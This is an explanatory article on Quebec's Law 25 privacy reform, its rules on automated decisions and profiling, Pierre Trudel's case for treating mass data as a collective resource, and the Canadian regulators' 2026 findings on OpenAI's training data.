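# Pierre Trudel on Quebec's Law 25, privacy reform and automated decision-making

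## Who Pierre Trudel is and how Law 25 came about

Pierre Trudel is a law professor at the Université de Montréal who works on media and internet law and writes a regular column for the Montreal daily Le Devoir. Law 25 is the common name for the Act that overhauled Quebec's privacy laws in 2021. It applies to public bodies and private businesses, and one of its new duties is to tell people when a decision about them is based exclusively on automated processing of their personal information. Trudel holds that when privacy law centres on the individual, operations that extract value from a whole population's data go without meaningful supervision.

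### Trudel's career

Trudel belongs to the Centre de recherche en droit public, the public-law research centre of the university's law faculty. He directed it from 1990 to 1995, and from 2003 to 2015 he was the first holder of the L.R. Wilson Chair in information technology law and electronic commerce, according to the profile *Pierre Trudel* by CAN-TECH Law, an association of Canadian technology lawyers. He worked on broadcasting before he turned to the internet. In 1986–88 he ran the research for a federal task force on broadcasting policy, and his books include *Droit de la radio et de la télévision* and *Droit du cyberespace*. Later he sat on the expert committee that reviewed Canada's telecommunications and broadcasting laws, and he co-chaired a group advising the Department of Canadian Heritage on harmful speech online, according to the biography at the end of his lecture *La culture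 numérique* (2024). The Royal Society of Canada elected him in 2017 and, in its profile *M. Pierre Trudel*, credits him with pioneering work on the theory of information law.

Trudel has written repeatedly about Quebec's 2001 Act to establish a legal framework for information technology (the IT Framework Act). He published a fifty-page article on it in the Revue du notariat, *Notions nouvelles pour encadrer l'information à l'ère du numérique* (2004). *Internet Liability in Québec Civil Law* (2008), his report for a National Judicial Institute seminar, explains the liability of intermediaries that host, archive, search for or transmit documents. Éditions Yvon Blais published his book-length introduction to the Act in 2012, according to the bibliographic site Grafiati. Trudel was therefore an obvious person to ask when Quebec's justice ministry wanted advice in 2023 on updating the Act.

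### Quebec's laws before the reform

Three statutes matter here, and all three are still in force.

The oldest is the 1982 Act on access to documents held by public bodies and the protection of personal information (the Access Act). It lets anyone ask a public body for its documents and requires that body to protect the information it holds about individuals. The term "public body" covers ministries, municipalities, schools, universities and health institutions, but not the courts, according to *Loi sur l'accès aux documents des organismes publics* (2023), the working copy of the Act that Quebec's privacy regulator circulated.

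The Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector (the Private Sector Act) dates from June 1993 and took effect on 1 January 1994. Quebec was the first Canadian jurisdiction to legislate on privacy in private business, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has acknowledged. The federal equivalent did not take full effect until 2004.

The legislature adopted the IT Framework Act on 21 June 2001. The explanatory notes in the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Loi concernant le cadre juridique des technologies de l'information* (2001) put legal certainty first, meaning that a document should have the same legal value whatever its medium. Gautrais, Trudel and Vermeys (2023), in *LCCJTI+*, name three original aims, which were to help electronic commerce by removing legal irritants, to give people some guidance on security and, more unusually for the time,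 to include some protection for civil liberties. Because of that third aim, a statute about documents also contains Quebec's special rules on biometric data, such as fingerprints and faces.

The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), which enforces the two privacy Acts, had asked for reform for about a decade. In its five-year report of 2011, it warned that adapting the laws to the digital environment was urgent, and it repeated the call for both Acts in 2016, as the Ligue des droits et libertés (2020), a Quebec civil liberties group, later reminded legislators. In a brief before the 2016 report, the CAI wrote that the privacy regime needed reform as a whole rather than in pieces. The CAI sent the report, *Rétablir l'équilibre* (2016), to the responsible minister in September 2016, and Gratton, a privacy lawyer, noted its public release on 3 October.

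Trudel had a small part in this stage as one of the four members of the Quebec Bar's working group on access to information. The Bar thanked them in *Commentaires et observations sur le Rapport quinquennal 2016* (2017), its brief responding to the CAI. The brief presents the Bar's position, so its views can't be attributed to Trudel personally.

Two large data leaks and a new European law added to the pressure for reform. In *Avis sur le projet de loi no 64* (2020), the public servants' union SFPQ wrote that the whole population had been waiting for a reform since the leaks at the Quebec financial group Desjardins and at Capital One. The European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and Pierre-Luc Déziel, a law professor at Université Laval, told ULaval nouvelles that it had become the international model and had inspired Quebec's new law.

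### From Bill 64 to Law 25

Sonia LeBel, then justice minister, tabled Bill 64 on 12 June 2020. Her office, in *Projet de loi 64* (2020), promised to give citizens back "full control" of their personal information, and LeBel added that this would restore their trust. Trudel thinks individual control is an inadequate basis for protecting privacy. In the same announcement, her office proposed a right to have a business erase information it had no legal ground to collect or no longer needed, a named person in charge of privacy in every organisation, and fines of up to $25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

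The National Assembly's Committee on Institutions held hearings on 22, 23, 24 and 29 September 2020. The CAI presented its brief, *Projet de loi no 64* (2020), on the last day. The SFPQ headed its comments "Une réforme inaboutie" (an unfinished reform). But members approved the bill in principle by 120 votes to none on 20 October 2020, according to the Assemblée nationale du Québec's *Projet de loi n° 64* (2021).

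The bill then took most of a year to pass. Simon Jolin-Barrette took it over from LeBel on the first day of hearings, and Éric Caire took it over from him in February 2021. The committee was still going through the text clause by clause on 24 August 2021, and it reported back with amendments on 14 September. The Assembly adopted the bill 116 to none on 21 September. Royal assent followed the next afternoon (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2022). The Act is called Law 25 because it became chapter 25 of the laws of 2021.

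Law 25 amends about twenty existing laws, including the three above, as Doray and Laberge of the law firm Lavery explained to businesses in *Modifications aux lois sur la protection des renseignements personnels* (2021). (Raymond Doray had sat with Trudel on the Bar's working group.) The current obligations of businesses are therefore in the amended Private Sector Act, and those of ministries and cities are in the amended Access Act.

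In *Projet de loi no 64* (2021), Caire's office called the result the most ambitious in North America and said it would take effect in stages so that organisations could adapt. It took effect on three main dates.

The organisational duties began on 22 September 2022. Every business had to name a person in charge of protecting personal information and publish that person's title and contact details. It had to keep a register of confidentiality incidents, such as a leak or an unauthorised look at a file, and notify both the regulator and the people affected if an incident carried a risk of serious injury. A business that verified identities using biometrics had to tell the regulator beforehand. According to the CAI's *Loi 25* (2022), public bodies also had to set up an internal committee on access and privacy.

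Most of the reform took effect on 22 September 2023. The CAI's announcement that day, *Loi 25* (2023), lists a dozen items, including published governance policies, privacy impact assessments, new rules on consent, the highest privacy settings by default, and a right to have certain information de-indexed, so that a search for a person's name no longer leads to it. The rules on automated decisions in private business took effect the same day. The law firm Fasken's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector annotated* gives that date for sections 12 to 14 of the Private Sector Act.

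The right to data portability took effect on 22 September 2024. It lets people ask for a copy of their computerized information in a technological format, as the law firm Langlois explained in *The right to portability* (2024). According to BLG's *Québec Law 25 still has more to say*, the same date ended a year of leniency that the CAI had informally announced. In practice, enforcement of the main rules had therefore hardly started before the autumn of 2024, and any judgment of whether the law works should take that into account.

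### The basic concepts

The definitions below come from the amended Private Sector Act (*Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector*, 1993), in LégisQuébec's official consolidation, which is current to December 2025.

Personal information is any information about an individual that can be used to identify them, directly or indirectly. A file without names is still personal information if someone could work out who is in it, for example from a birth date and a postal code. The Act calls information "de-identified" once the direct identifiers are removed, but still applies to it. Some information is also "sensitive", because its nature (medical, biometric or otherwise intimate) or the context of its use creates a high expectation of privacy.

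Consent must be clear, free and informed, and given for specific purposes. The organisation must ask for consent to each purpose in plain language. A written request must be separate from any other information, so a clause in the terms of service is not enough. Consent lasts only as long as the purpose requires. A parent or tutor consents for a child under 14. Consent that does not meet these requirements has no effect.

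The consent rules are demanding in some respects, but a person who provides information after receiving the required notice thereby consents to its use for the purposes in the notice, with no separate signature. For sensitive information, a new purpose requires express consent. A business may also use information for certain new purposes without asking, such as preventing fraud, purposes with a direct and relevant connection to the original one, or research and statistics with de-identified data where the use is necessary. Under the consent guidelines that the CAI finalised in October 2023 after a public consultation, a person's agreement does not authorise an organisation to do anything with their information that it does not need to do.

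In a privacy impact assessment, an organisation analyses how a project will affect people's privacy before it can cause harm. A business must conduct one whenever it plans to acquire, develop or overhaul an information system or electronic service that involves personal information. It must conduct another before it sends personal information outside Quebec, considering how sensitive the information is, how the recipient will use it, what safeguards will apply and what the law is like at the destination. The business may transfer the information only if the assessment finds that it would be adequately protected. The effort must be proportionate to the stakes, so a corner shop's new booking tool needs a less extensive assessment than a bank's system. In its five-year report *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), the CAI asked the legislature to create specific breaches for failing to conduct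 a required assessment and to make organisations keep an internal register of their assessments.

In *Semaine du droit à l'information*, the CAI describes its mission as promoting access to documents and privacy, supervising organisations, and sitting as an administrative tribunal that hears disputes over requests. It may open an inquiry into a business on its own initiative or after a complaint, which can be anonymous. It may also demand documents from anyone and order corrective measures. Its resources are modest for these duties. The CAI reports a budget of $8.3 million and 73 authorised full-time positions in 2021–22, compared with $12.2 million and 92 positions in 2026–27. It considers this insufficient, which is plausible because in the same period it began enforcing Law 25 and a separate law on health information.

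One of the two kinds of penalty is the monetary administrative penalty, which the CAI can impose on businesses without going to court first. The maximum is $50,000 for a natural person and, for everyone else, $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the preceding year, whichever is greater. An official designated by the CAI, who sits in none of its divisions, decides whether to impose the penalty. The CAI must publish the criteria that guide the official, including how serious and repeated the failure was, how many people it affected and the offender's ability to pay. The official must first send a notice of non-compliance and give the business a chance to respond. The business can avoid the penalty by giving an undertaking to fix the problem, if the CAI accepts the undertaking and the business keeps to it. Otherwise, the business can ask for a review and then go to the Court of Québec.

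Penal proceedings carry the heavier penalties. In *Loi 25 sur la protection des renseignements personnels des citoyens du Québec* (2023), the responsible minister's office gave the maximum fine as $25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. These maximums are the figures that made headlines.

When the bill was tabled and again when it was adopted, the government emphasized that it brought political parties under privacy law for the first time. But the Private Sector Act treats a political party as a natural person for the purpose of penalties, so the maximum administrative penalty for a party is $50,000.

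### Trudel's writings on data and algorithms

Trudel's position since the reform has to be pieced together from several kinds of text, some of them co-written. The earliest of the main texts is the report on the IT Framework Act, which he signed with his Université de Montréal colleagues Vincent Gautrais and Nicolas Vermeys on 28 November 2023. The justice ministry had commissioned it that March, but Gautrais and colleagues state that it expresses only their own position. Trudel's lecture on digital culture, under his name alone, followed on 4 June 2024. His speaker's notes repeat a passage on changing risks from the joint report almost word for word, but the lecture also develops his case for treating mass data as a collective resource. A book chapter followed in 2025. Over the same period, he has also written columns for newspaper readers in Le Devoir, without co-authors.

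## What Law 25 requires for automated decisions and profiling

Law 25 added nearly identical rules on automated decisions to two statutes. Section 12.1 of the Private Sector Act binds businesses, and section 65.2 of the Access Act binds public bodies. The steps below apply to both. They give a person information about the decision and a chance to respond to it, but they do not restrict what an organisation may automate.

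### The rule step by step

In LégisQuébec's text of the Private Sector Act, the duty applies when a business bases a decision about someone "exclusively" on automated processing of personal information. The rule does not mention artificial intelligence, so it covers a formula that rejects every applicant below a set income as well as a neural network. RCGT's *Law 25* gives the same interpretation.

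The government gives public bodies a checklist in the Gouvernement du Québec's *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*. It has four questions:

1. Is there a decision about a natural person?
2. Will the decision affect that person, for example by refusing a grant, a loan, a job or a place at a school?
3. Does it rely on personal information?
4. Does it rely exclusively on automated processing, with no human intervention that has real repercussions?

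On the government's checklist, a single "no" puts the decision outside section 65.2 of the Access Act. The question about effects is the government's interpretation, but the section, as LégisQuébec publishes it, covers any decision, large or small. A public body that follows the checklist could therefore leave out minor decisions that the section covers on a literal reading.

The organisation must tell the person that the decision was fully automated no later than when it announces the decision. Bill 64 originally required notice at or before the time of the decision, but the parliamentary committee relaxed this in its amendments to the *Act to modernize legislative provisions as regards the protection of personal information*. The change matters mainly when the decision isn't announced immediately. If an agency's system decides a benefit claim on Monday and the letter goes out three weeks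 later, the agency can now give notice in that letter.

Everything else the person learns depends on asking. On request, the organisation must disclose the personal information it used, the reasons for the decision and the "principal factors and parameters" that led to it. It must also tell the person about the right to have that information corrected. (It is odd that people have to ask before the organisation must tell them about this right.)

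The reasons for the decision are the most valuable item on the list. Scholars of the European rules disagree about whether people there can demand an explanation of their own case or only a general description of the system. Quebec's wording favours an explanation of the individual case, because the reasons and factors must be the ones that led to "the decision". On this reading, a general description of the software would not be enough. But the organisation has to give only the principal factors, and neither section requires it to hand over the code or the full model.

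Finally, the person must have an opportunity to submit observations to a member of staff "who is in a position to review the decision". A call-centre employee who can only relay the result does not qualify. Neither section expressly requires the organisation to tell people about this opportunity, but the government's guide includes it in the compulsory notice, along with the reviewer's contact details.

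Two other duties support these steps. A business that uses personal information to make a decision about someone must make sure the information is accurate and up to date, and must keep it for at least a year after the decision. Without the second duty, a business could delete the information before anyone asked to see it.

### What the rule does not give, and how Europe differs

Quebec's rule does not ban fully automated decisions, and people have no right to refuse one in advance or to insist that a human decide instead. The person who reviews a decision must be able to change it, but neither section requires the reviewer to change it, make a new decision or give reasons for leaving the original in place.

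Unlike Law 25, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a view and a way to contest the decision. Article 22 also restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

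A European company therefore needs a specific justification before it automates an important decision, whereas section 12.1 requires none from a Quebec company, although the general rules on consent and purpose still apply. The difference shrinks once a European company can rely on one of the exceptions, because the person then gets a human reviewer and a chance to comment, much as in Quebec. Quebec's provision is broader in one respect, since it applies however minor the decision, but it does not include the right to contest the decision.

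### How much human involvement is enough

The duties apply only when a decision is based "exclusively" on automated processing, so none of them applies if a person takes a real part in the decision.

According to the Gouvernement du Québec, human intervention takes a decision outside the rule only if it has real repercussions on the decision. RCGT likewise advises that the involvement must be significant, and that a technical step or automatic validation without real decision-making power is not enough. On both accounts, the rule still applies if the employee at the end of the process cannot change the decision. Neither text has the force of law, and the government wrote its guide for public bodies, not businesses.

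A process is harder to classify when an employee has full authority to depart from the program's recommendation but almost never does. The program may usually be right, or the employee may have too many files to review each one carefully. The guide sets no minimum time for a review and no rate of disagreement that would show the review was real. An organisation has to classify its own process, and it has an obvious interest in finding that its employees play a real part in the decisions.

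### An invented example: one loan, refused twice

Suppose Nadia applies online to a Quebec lender for an $8,000 loan. The lender's program calculates a score of 580 from her income, debts and payment history. The lender requires 620, so the program refuses the loan and emails her, without any employee seeing the file.

Section 12.1 applies, so the lender must tell Nadia, in the email at the latest, that the decision was fully automated. If she asks, it must also show her the information it used and explain what led to the refusal, for instance that two late payments lowered her score the most and that the minimum score was 620. She discovers that one of the late payments belongs to someone else with the same name. She can have it corrected and present her case to an employee who can approve the loan. But section 12.1 does not require the lender to rerun the program or lend her the money.

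Now suppose the program only recommends a refusal. An employee, Marc, opens the file, looks at the score and reads Nadia's pay slips. He has the authority to approve the loan and considers doing so, but refuses it. Section 12.1 no longer applies, even though the score, the mistaken late payment and the result are the same. Nadia therefore loses its rights to learn that a program scored her, get the reasons for the refusal and put her case to a reviewer. She keeps her general rights to see her file and correct errors in it, and the lender must still use accurate information.

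If Marc could only click "confirm", the decision would still be exclusively automated under the government's interpretation, and Nadia would again have her rights. But she cannot see what Marc did. The refusal email might be the same in all three versions, and if the lender wrongly concludes that Marc's click was a real review, she may never learn that she had a right to ask about the decision.

European law goes further in cases like Marc's. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a credit score, if the lender draws strongly on that score. If Nadia's score came from a credit agency and Marc nearly always followed it, she could invoke Article 22 despite his review.

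### The profiling rule

Section 8.1 of the Private Sector Act and section 65.0.1 of the Access Act set separate rules for profiling. Both define it as collecting and using personal information to assess a person's characteristics, such as work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests or behaviour. Profiling does not require a decision, so a shopping app that infers from a customer's purchases that she is probably pregnant is profiling her even if the shop never acts on the inference.

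Before an organisation collects personal information from a person through technology with functions that can identify, locate or profile them, it must tell the person that it uses such technology and explain how to activate those functions. It must also give the ordinary notice about purposes and rights.

Section 8.1 is narrower than the definition of profiling suggests, because it covers only information collected "from the person concerned". A company that builds profiles from data bought from a broker is profiling people, but it does not fit the section's wording. The wording also fits inferences poorly. The CAI pointed out in 2020 that words such as "collect" suit information that people provide better than information that an algorithm deduces about them.

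It is less clear whether the functions must be off by default. Bill 64 originally required organisations to tell people about the means available, "if any", to *deactivate* the functions. That wording allowed profiling to be on from the start, and organisations had to explain how to turn it off only if they offered a way to do so. The committee removed "if any" and replaced "deactivate" with "activate".

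The argument for off by default rests on this change. It makes little sense to tell people how to activate something that is already running, and the committee must have meant something by reversing the verb. The argument against it is that section 8.1, on its face, only imposes a duty to inform and has no language about default settings. The legislature regulated those expressly in section 9.1, which requires a business that offers a technological product or service to the public to set any privacy settings to the highest level of confidentiality by default.

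Whether section 8.1 requires profiling to be off by default or only requires notice matters most where section 9.1 does not apply. Section 9.1 exempts privacy settings for browser cookies, for example, but section 8.1 does not. If profiling must be off by default, a website cannot use cookies to profile a visitor until the visitor turns profiling on. If notice is enough, the website can start at once, provided it complies with the rest of the Act. Section 9.1 also does not cover software that an employer uses to measure its staff's productivity, because the employer does not offer it to the public. A strict reading of section 8.1 would let each employee decide whether the measuring starts.

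The off-by-default reading is stronger because the other makes the word "activate" almost redundant. However, the legislature left the matter unsettled when one more sentence could have resolved it.

### What critics asked for in 2020

Many of these gaps were visible while Bill 64 was before the committee. In September 2020, the CAI objected to the word "exclusively" because it worried that an organisation could escape the rule by giving a human a tiny part in an otherwise automated process.

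Quebec's human rights commission called the new rule necessary but insufficient in its brief, *Mémoire à la Commission des institutions de l'Assemblée nationale* (Berwald, Carpentier and Forcier, 2020). It noted that public bodies also affect people's rights when they use software to help officials decide, and that the bill gave people no rights in those cases.

They also doubted that explanations would protect people as much as legislators hoped. A right to an explanation leaves the burden of challenging the decision on the person affected. It also misses part of the problem, because privacy law covers information about identifiable people and a predictive model may contain none. They borrowed an example from the Dutch law professor Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in which a model predicts that 80% of the people in a postal code pay their bills late. The prediction is not personal information,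 so privacy law applies only when someone uses it to judge a particular resident. By then, someone has already decided to treat the whole neighbourhood as a bad risk.

In *La protection des renseignements personnels n'est pas qu'une affaire de vie privée*, a summary of its requests, Quebec's human rights commission (the Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse) also asked for a right to object to technology that identifies, locates or profiles people and a right to deactivate it.

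The table compares the main requests of the two commissions with the law now in force.

| Request | Who made it | In the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "exclusively" | Both | No |
| Let people submit observations to a public body's staff, as they could to a business's | CAI | Yes |
| Right to human intervention | Human rights commission | In part, through the staff member who can review the decision |
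| Right to contest the result | Human rights commission | No |
| Useful information about the system's logic, explained by qualified staff | CAI | In part: reasons and principal factors, but no duty to have staff explain them |
| Notice of the decision's expected consequences | CAI | No |
| Analysis of the algorithm's impact on all fundamental rights before launch | CAI | No, though the government recommends an algorithmic impact analysis to public bodies |
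| Remove "if any" from the profiling rule | CAI | Yes |
| Highest privacy settings by default in public bodies' services | CAI | Yes |
| No profiling with sensitive information without express consent or legal authority | CAI | Not as a separate rule |
| Right to object to profiling technology | Human rights commission | No |

The CAI largely got what it wanted on the profiling rule and on equal treatment of the public sector. Before the committee's amendment, section 12.1 would have let someone refused by a bank's software put their case to an employee, but section 65.2 would not have given that right to someone refused by a ministry's software. Neither commission secured the removal of "exclusively", which would have extended the rule on automated decisions to the most people.

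The Ligue des droits et libertés was harsher in tone. In *Projet de loi 64 sur la protection des renseignements personnels* (2020), a press release for its appearance before the committee, the group's spokesperson, Dominique Peschard, called the text a "bulldozer" bill with failings at several levels. The group agreed that the old laws were inadequate for the internet and AI. Its brief devoted a chapter to technologies that identify, locate and profile people, including the deactivation of those functions, and discussed opt-in and opt-out for web browsing.

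### Penalties and decisions so far

Section 90.1 of the Private Sector Act expressly allows a monetary administrative penalty against a business that fails to inform someone about a fully automated decision or gives that person no opportunity to submit observations. The usual maximum for administrative penalties applies. The CAI's designated official has two years from the breach to impose the penalty, which is a short time for a failure to inform, because the people affected may not know they have anything to complain about.

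The heavier fines in penal proceedings are less directly available because the list of offences in section 91 does not include section 12.1. A business could still face such a fine if it ignored a CAI order to comply, or if its use of the information was itself unlawful.

The list of administrative penalties also omits the profiling rule in section 8.1, although it covers failures to give the ordinary notice under section 8. The CAI could argue that a business that profiles people without the required notice is collecting information "in contravention of the law", which is a listed violation. That argument seems sound, but an express reference to section 8.1 would be more certain.

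Public bodies do not face these administrative penalties, which exist only under the Private Sector Act. People can also go to court under either Act. If an organisation unlawfully infringes their rights, intentionally or through gross fault, and causes injury, the court must award punitive damages of at least $1,000.

The CAI's 2025 ruling on the grocery chain Metro gives some idea of how it approaches this kind of technology, though the dispute was about biometrics. Metro planned to use facial recognition. Under section 44 of the IT Framework Act, an organisation that verifies or confirms people's identity with biometric data must tell the CAI beforehand and obtain express consent. According to Mondaq's *Québec's Commission de l'accès à l'information adopts a broad and liberal interpretation*, Metro argued that identifying someone is different from verifying or confirming an identity, and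 that the steps described in section 44 would not happen simultaneously in its system. The CAI held that section 44 applied anyway. Since it read section 44 so broadly, the CAI might also treat a lender's decision as exclusively automated when an employee only clicks "confirm", but the Metro ruling does not settle what "exclusively" means in section 12.1 or whether section 8.1 requires profiling to be off by default.

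## Why Trudel thinks privacy law aimed at individuals falls short

Every right in the rules on automated decisions belongs to one person and concerns that person's own file. Trudel thinks this is the wrong starting point for data that a whole population produces. He argues this in his June 2024 lecture on digital culture and in the book chapter that followed. He had posted the chapter's abstract on his website by February 2024, before the lecture.

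### The argument, step by step

In *Big data*, Trudel (2025) starts from the fact that all connected objects produce data. In the lecture, he describes mass data as the product of everything people do where they live, together with the objects they control. He says the data concern the community once someone pools them.

Trudel also argues that one person's data reveal information about other people. He quotes Pierre Bellanger, a French radio executive who writes on digital sovereignty. Bellanger accepts that each piece of data remains personal, but says the pieces now form an inseparable whole. Anyone who lets an app read their contacts, photos, calendar or mail also hands over information about other people, without having the right to do so.

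Consent doesn't fit this situation, because each person agrees only for themselves. Trudel scorns the usual advice. He says people who amuse themselves by changing their default settings, or put on a show of quitting Google and Instagram, naively assume that the whole matter is a "contract" between a user and a company that swears it cares about their data.

Companies make money from the pooled data. Trudel's examples are programmatic advertising, in which software buys and places ads automatically, and Spotify's suggested playlists. In the chapter's abstract, he adds targeted marketing and, soon, AI predictions of people's movements and health. He argues that a legal framework centred on individuals leaves these operations without meaningful supervision, so "accidents" happen and the law then tries to repair the damage. He cites Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained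 Facebook data through a personality quiz. The case fits his argument because about 270,000 people installed the quiz app, but Facebook estimated that it exposed the data of up to 87 million, mostly friends of those who had installed it.

Trudel concludes that mass data come from the community and that the law should treat them as a collective resource. That status would justify legislation to protect or restore "data sovereignty", roughly a democratic state's power to set the rules for the data its population produces. He would keep the ordinary rules on individual privacy, which he says apply again if someone uses the data to identify a person.

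The last step is the hardest to accept, because joint production doesn't by itself give a community a claim. People jointly produce many things that no one owns, such as a language or the traffic on a road. Trudel also argues that when data are used to create value, the community's interest is generally much greater than any individual's. This is plausible for a playlist, since one listener's history is worth very little alone, but less obvious for a health prediction, where the person concerned may have far more at stake than anyone else.

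### What consent cannot settle: a shared contact list

Suppose Léa installs a messaging app and lets it read her 300 contacts, including Karim, who has never used the app. Under Quebec's Act, a business must normally collect information from the person concerned, and needs that person's consent to collect it from someone else, so Léa cannot agree on Karim's behalf. In practice, though, the app cannot easily ask Karim for consent until it has his number.

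Now suppose the company does ask, Karim refuses and the company deletes his entry. This makes almost no difference to the patterns in the data, because most of his neighbours and colleagues have agreed. From their data the company can still work out who knows whom in the town and what people of Karim's age and district tend to buy, and it can sell advertising aimed at his street.

If half the town refused, the patterns would be less reliable. But the residents would be making that collective decision through thousands of separate clicks, without seeing what the others choose. None of them can decide whether a company should be allowed to map the town's friendships at all, what it may sell, or whether the town should receive anything in return.

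### How far the criticism applies to Law 25

In the chapter's abstract, Trudel criticises "current privacy laws" without naming Law 25, and the Quebec statute he names in the lecture is the IT Framework Act. Applying his criticism to Law 25 is an inference, though a reasonable one. When the government tabled Bill 64, the Cabinet de la ministre de la Justice du Québec said it was acting because Quebecers' personal information belongs to them, and promised to strengthen consent. Trudel rejects this individual view, but the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec still holds much the same one. In its *Enquête conjointe sur OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), it called consent a central element of the Act because it lets people control the use and disclosure of their information.

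Still, several of Law 25's requirements do not depend on anyone's consent. Businesses must carry out impact assessments, put someone in charge of privacy, and destroy or anonymise information once it has served the purpose for which they collected it, a duty the Cabinet du ministre délégué à la Transformation numérique gouvernementale stressed when the bill passed. These duties, like the older rule against collecting more than is needed, bind a business even if every customer clicks "accept" without reading, so "without meaningful supervision" is too strong a description of Quebec's law.

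A narrower version of Trudel's argument still holds, because all these duties apply only to personal information. A retailer that has finished with a million customers' purchase records may anonymise them and keep using them for serious and legitimate purposes. Anonymising protects the customers' identities and leaves the retailer with the commercially useful patterns. The law therefore deals with exposure but does very little about who controls and profits from the pooled data.

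### Data trusts and duties of loyalty

Other Quebec scholars share Trudel's doubts about the existing approach. Oulai (2023), in *L’exigence du consentement en matière de protection des données*, writes that targeted advertising and AI have tested Quebec and federal privacy statutes, and asks how the law can protect data while encouraging people to circulate and exploit them. Albert-Rochette, Lavis and Meunier (2023), in *Protection de la vie privée dans le contexte des plateformes en ligne*, go further, describing individual consent as the cornerstone of an individualist view of privacy that seems ill-suited to web giants whose business depends on analysing personal data. They also examine the limits of two alternatives, the data trust and a fiduciary duty of loyalty. Their article appeared in a journal published by Trudel's research centre.

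In a data trust, a trustee manages data for a set purpose and decides who may use them and on what terms. *De la fiducie de données en droit civil québécois* (2021), an article in the McGill Law Journal, analyses how this common-law idea could work in Quebec, where a trust is a "patrimony by appropriation", a separate fund of property dedicated to a purpose, which neither the person who set it up nor the trustee owns. A data trust suits Trudel's concern because a trustee can bargain for thousands of people at once. But someone has to put the data into the trust. If each person contributes their own, the trust again depends on individual consent, and Léa still can't contribute Karim's number. If the platform already has the data, it has little reason to hand control to a trustee unless a law forces it to.

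Under a duty of loyalty, a platform would have to act in its users' interests, somewhat as a lawyer must for a client. Users would no longer need to read privacy policies to protect themselves. But an advertising platform makes money by using their data for other people's purposes, so a strict duty would threaten its business, while a mild one might change little. A duty owed to users would also leave out people who don't use the platform, such as Karim.

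### Who would hold a collective right, and against whom?

A slide title in Trudel's lecture presents the idea of a collective right to mass data as a question. His abstract uses the phrase "data sovereignty in democratic states", which suggests that the state would act for the community. Quebec already has a model for this in a 2009 statute that declares water a collective resource, makes the state its custodian and lets the Attorney General sue those who damage it. A similar law for data might let the state license large-scale uses, charge for them or forbid some.

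The right would presumably apply first to platforms, many of them foreign. But ministries and health agencies also pool data about the whole population, so a state that held the right would be supervising itself. It would also have a motive to permit profitable uses if it received a share of the revenue. An independent body could hold the right instead, but someone would have to give it a mandate.

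Members of a community may also disagree. A majority might approve a system that predicts illness or crime by neighbourhood, while the harm falls on people in the neighbourhoods it marks as risky. Individual rights protect people against such majority decisions, so a collective right would have to supplement those rights rather than replace them. Trudel's position is compatible with this, since he keeps privacy law for identifiable people.

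### The OpenAI investigation as a test

ChatGPT is a good test of whether existing law can regulate mass data, because OpenAI trained it on text written by millions of people who had never dealt with the company. The federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation in April 2023 after one person complained. A month later, the commissioner closed that complaint and began a joint investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, because the technology affected all Canadians. The four regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026.

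The regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began, and left out later models, image and video tools, and what customers built with the technology. OpenAI refused to let them inspect its systems. They relied on its written answers, interviews with employees and their own tests of the chatbot. Most of the training data came from publicly accessible websites, including social media and sites for children, and less than 1% from licensed datasets. OpenAI also used some users' conversations and examples written by its trainers. It called the personal information in its datasets incidental, but the regulators found that it had collected large amounts, some of it sensitive.

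The table gives the conclusions that the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec reached under the Private Sector Act. "Conditionally resolved" means that OpenAI broke the rule, but its new measures and promises should fix the problem.

| Subject | What the CAI found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and extent of collection | Legitimate purpose, but OpenAI collected too much from websites and licensed datasets | Conditionally resolved |
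| Consent and notice | No proof of adequate notice or consent for web data; late notice to users without accounts; training on chats switched on by default | Unresolved |
| Transparency and accuracy | No conclusion under Quebec's Act | None |
| Individual rights | People could not properly withdraw consent and have their information deleted | Conditionally resolved |
| Retention | OpenAI kept data for purposes it had not clearly explained to users | Unresolved |
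| Accountability | OpenAI launched ChatGPT without adequate privacy safeguards | Conditionally resolved |

The first finding counts against Trudel's argument. The CAI accepted that training a chatbot was a legitimate purpose and could serve the public interest, but held that the collection went beyond what was necessary and proportionate. It did not need to decide whether any particular person had consented. A law built around individuals could therefore limit how much data is pooled, at least after the data has been collected.

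The findings on consent support Trudel's argument more strongly. OpenAI argued that people who post information without restriction implicitly accept its reuse. The CAI answered that being on the web does not make information legally public, and that a third party may have posted it. It recommended that OpenAI take reasonable steps to ensure that people were told, when a site first collected their information, that others might gather it to train AI. It is hard to see how a company could do this reliably across billions of words.

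The other regulators faced the same difficulty and reached different conclusions. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the scraped data and could not obtain it under their laws. The federal commissioner accepted that OpenAI could rely on implied consent for future models, partly because of new safeguards and partly because more people now know how companies train AI. The commissioner was inferring each person's agreement from what the public has come to expect, which is different from each person making a choice.

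Deletion requests show the problem that Bellanger describes. OpenAI often could not remove personal information from a trained model. It could sometimes block it from appearing in answers, but only if it could confirm that the information concerned the requester alone, which it often couldn't.

The CAI applied the Act as amended, but its findings on necessity and consent do not show that Law 25 made the difference, because the Act already required both before the reform. OpenAI had also gathered most of the public web data for the two models before August 2023. The finding on default privacy settings does depend on the reform. The CAI found a breach of section 9.1, which governs those settings, only for the period after the section took effect on 22 September 2023. OpenAI argued that "confidentiality" settings cover only the disclosure of information to others, and the CAI replied that they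 also cover its collection and use.

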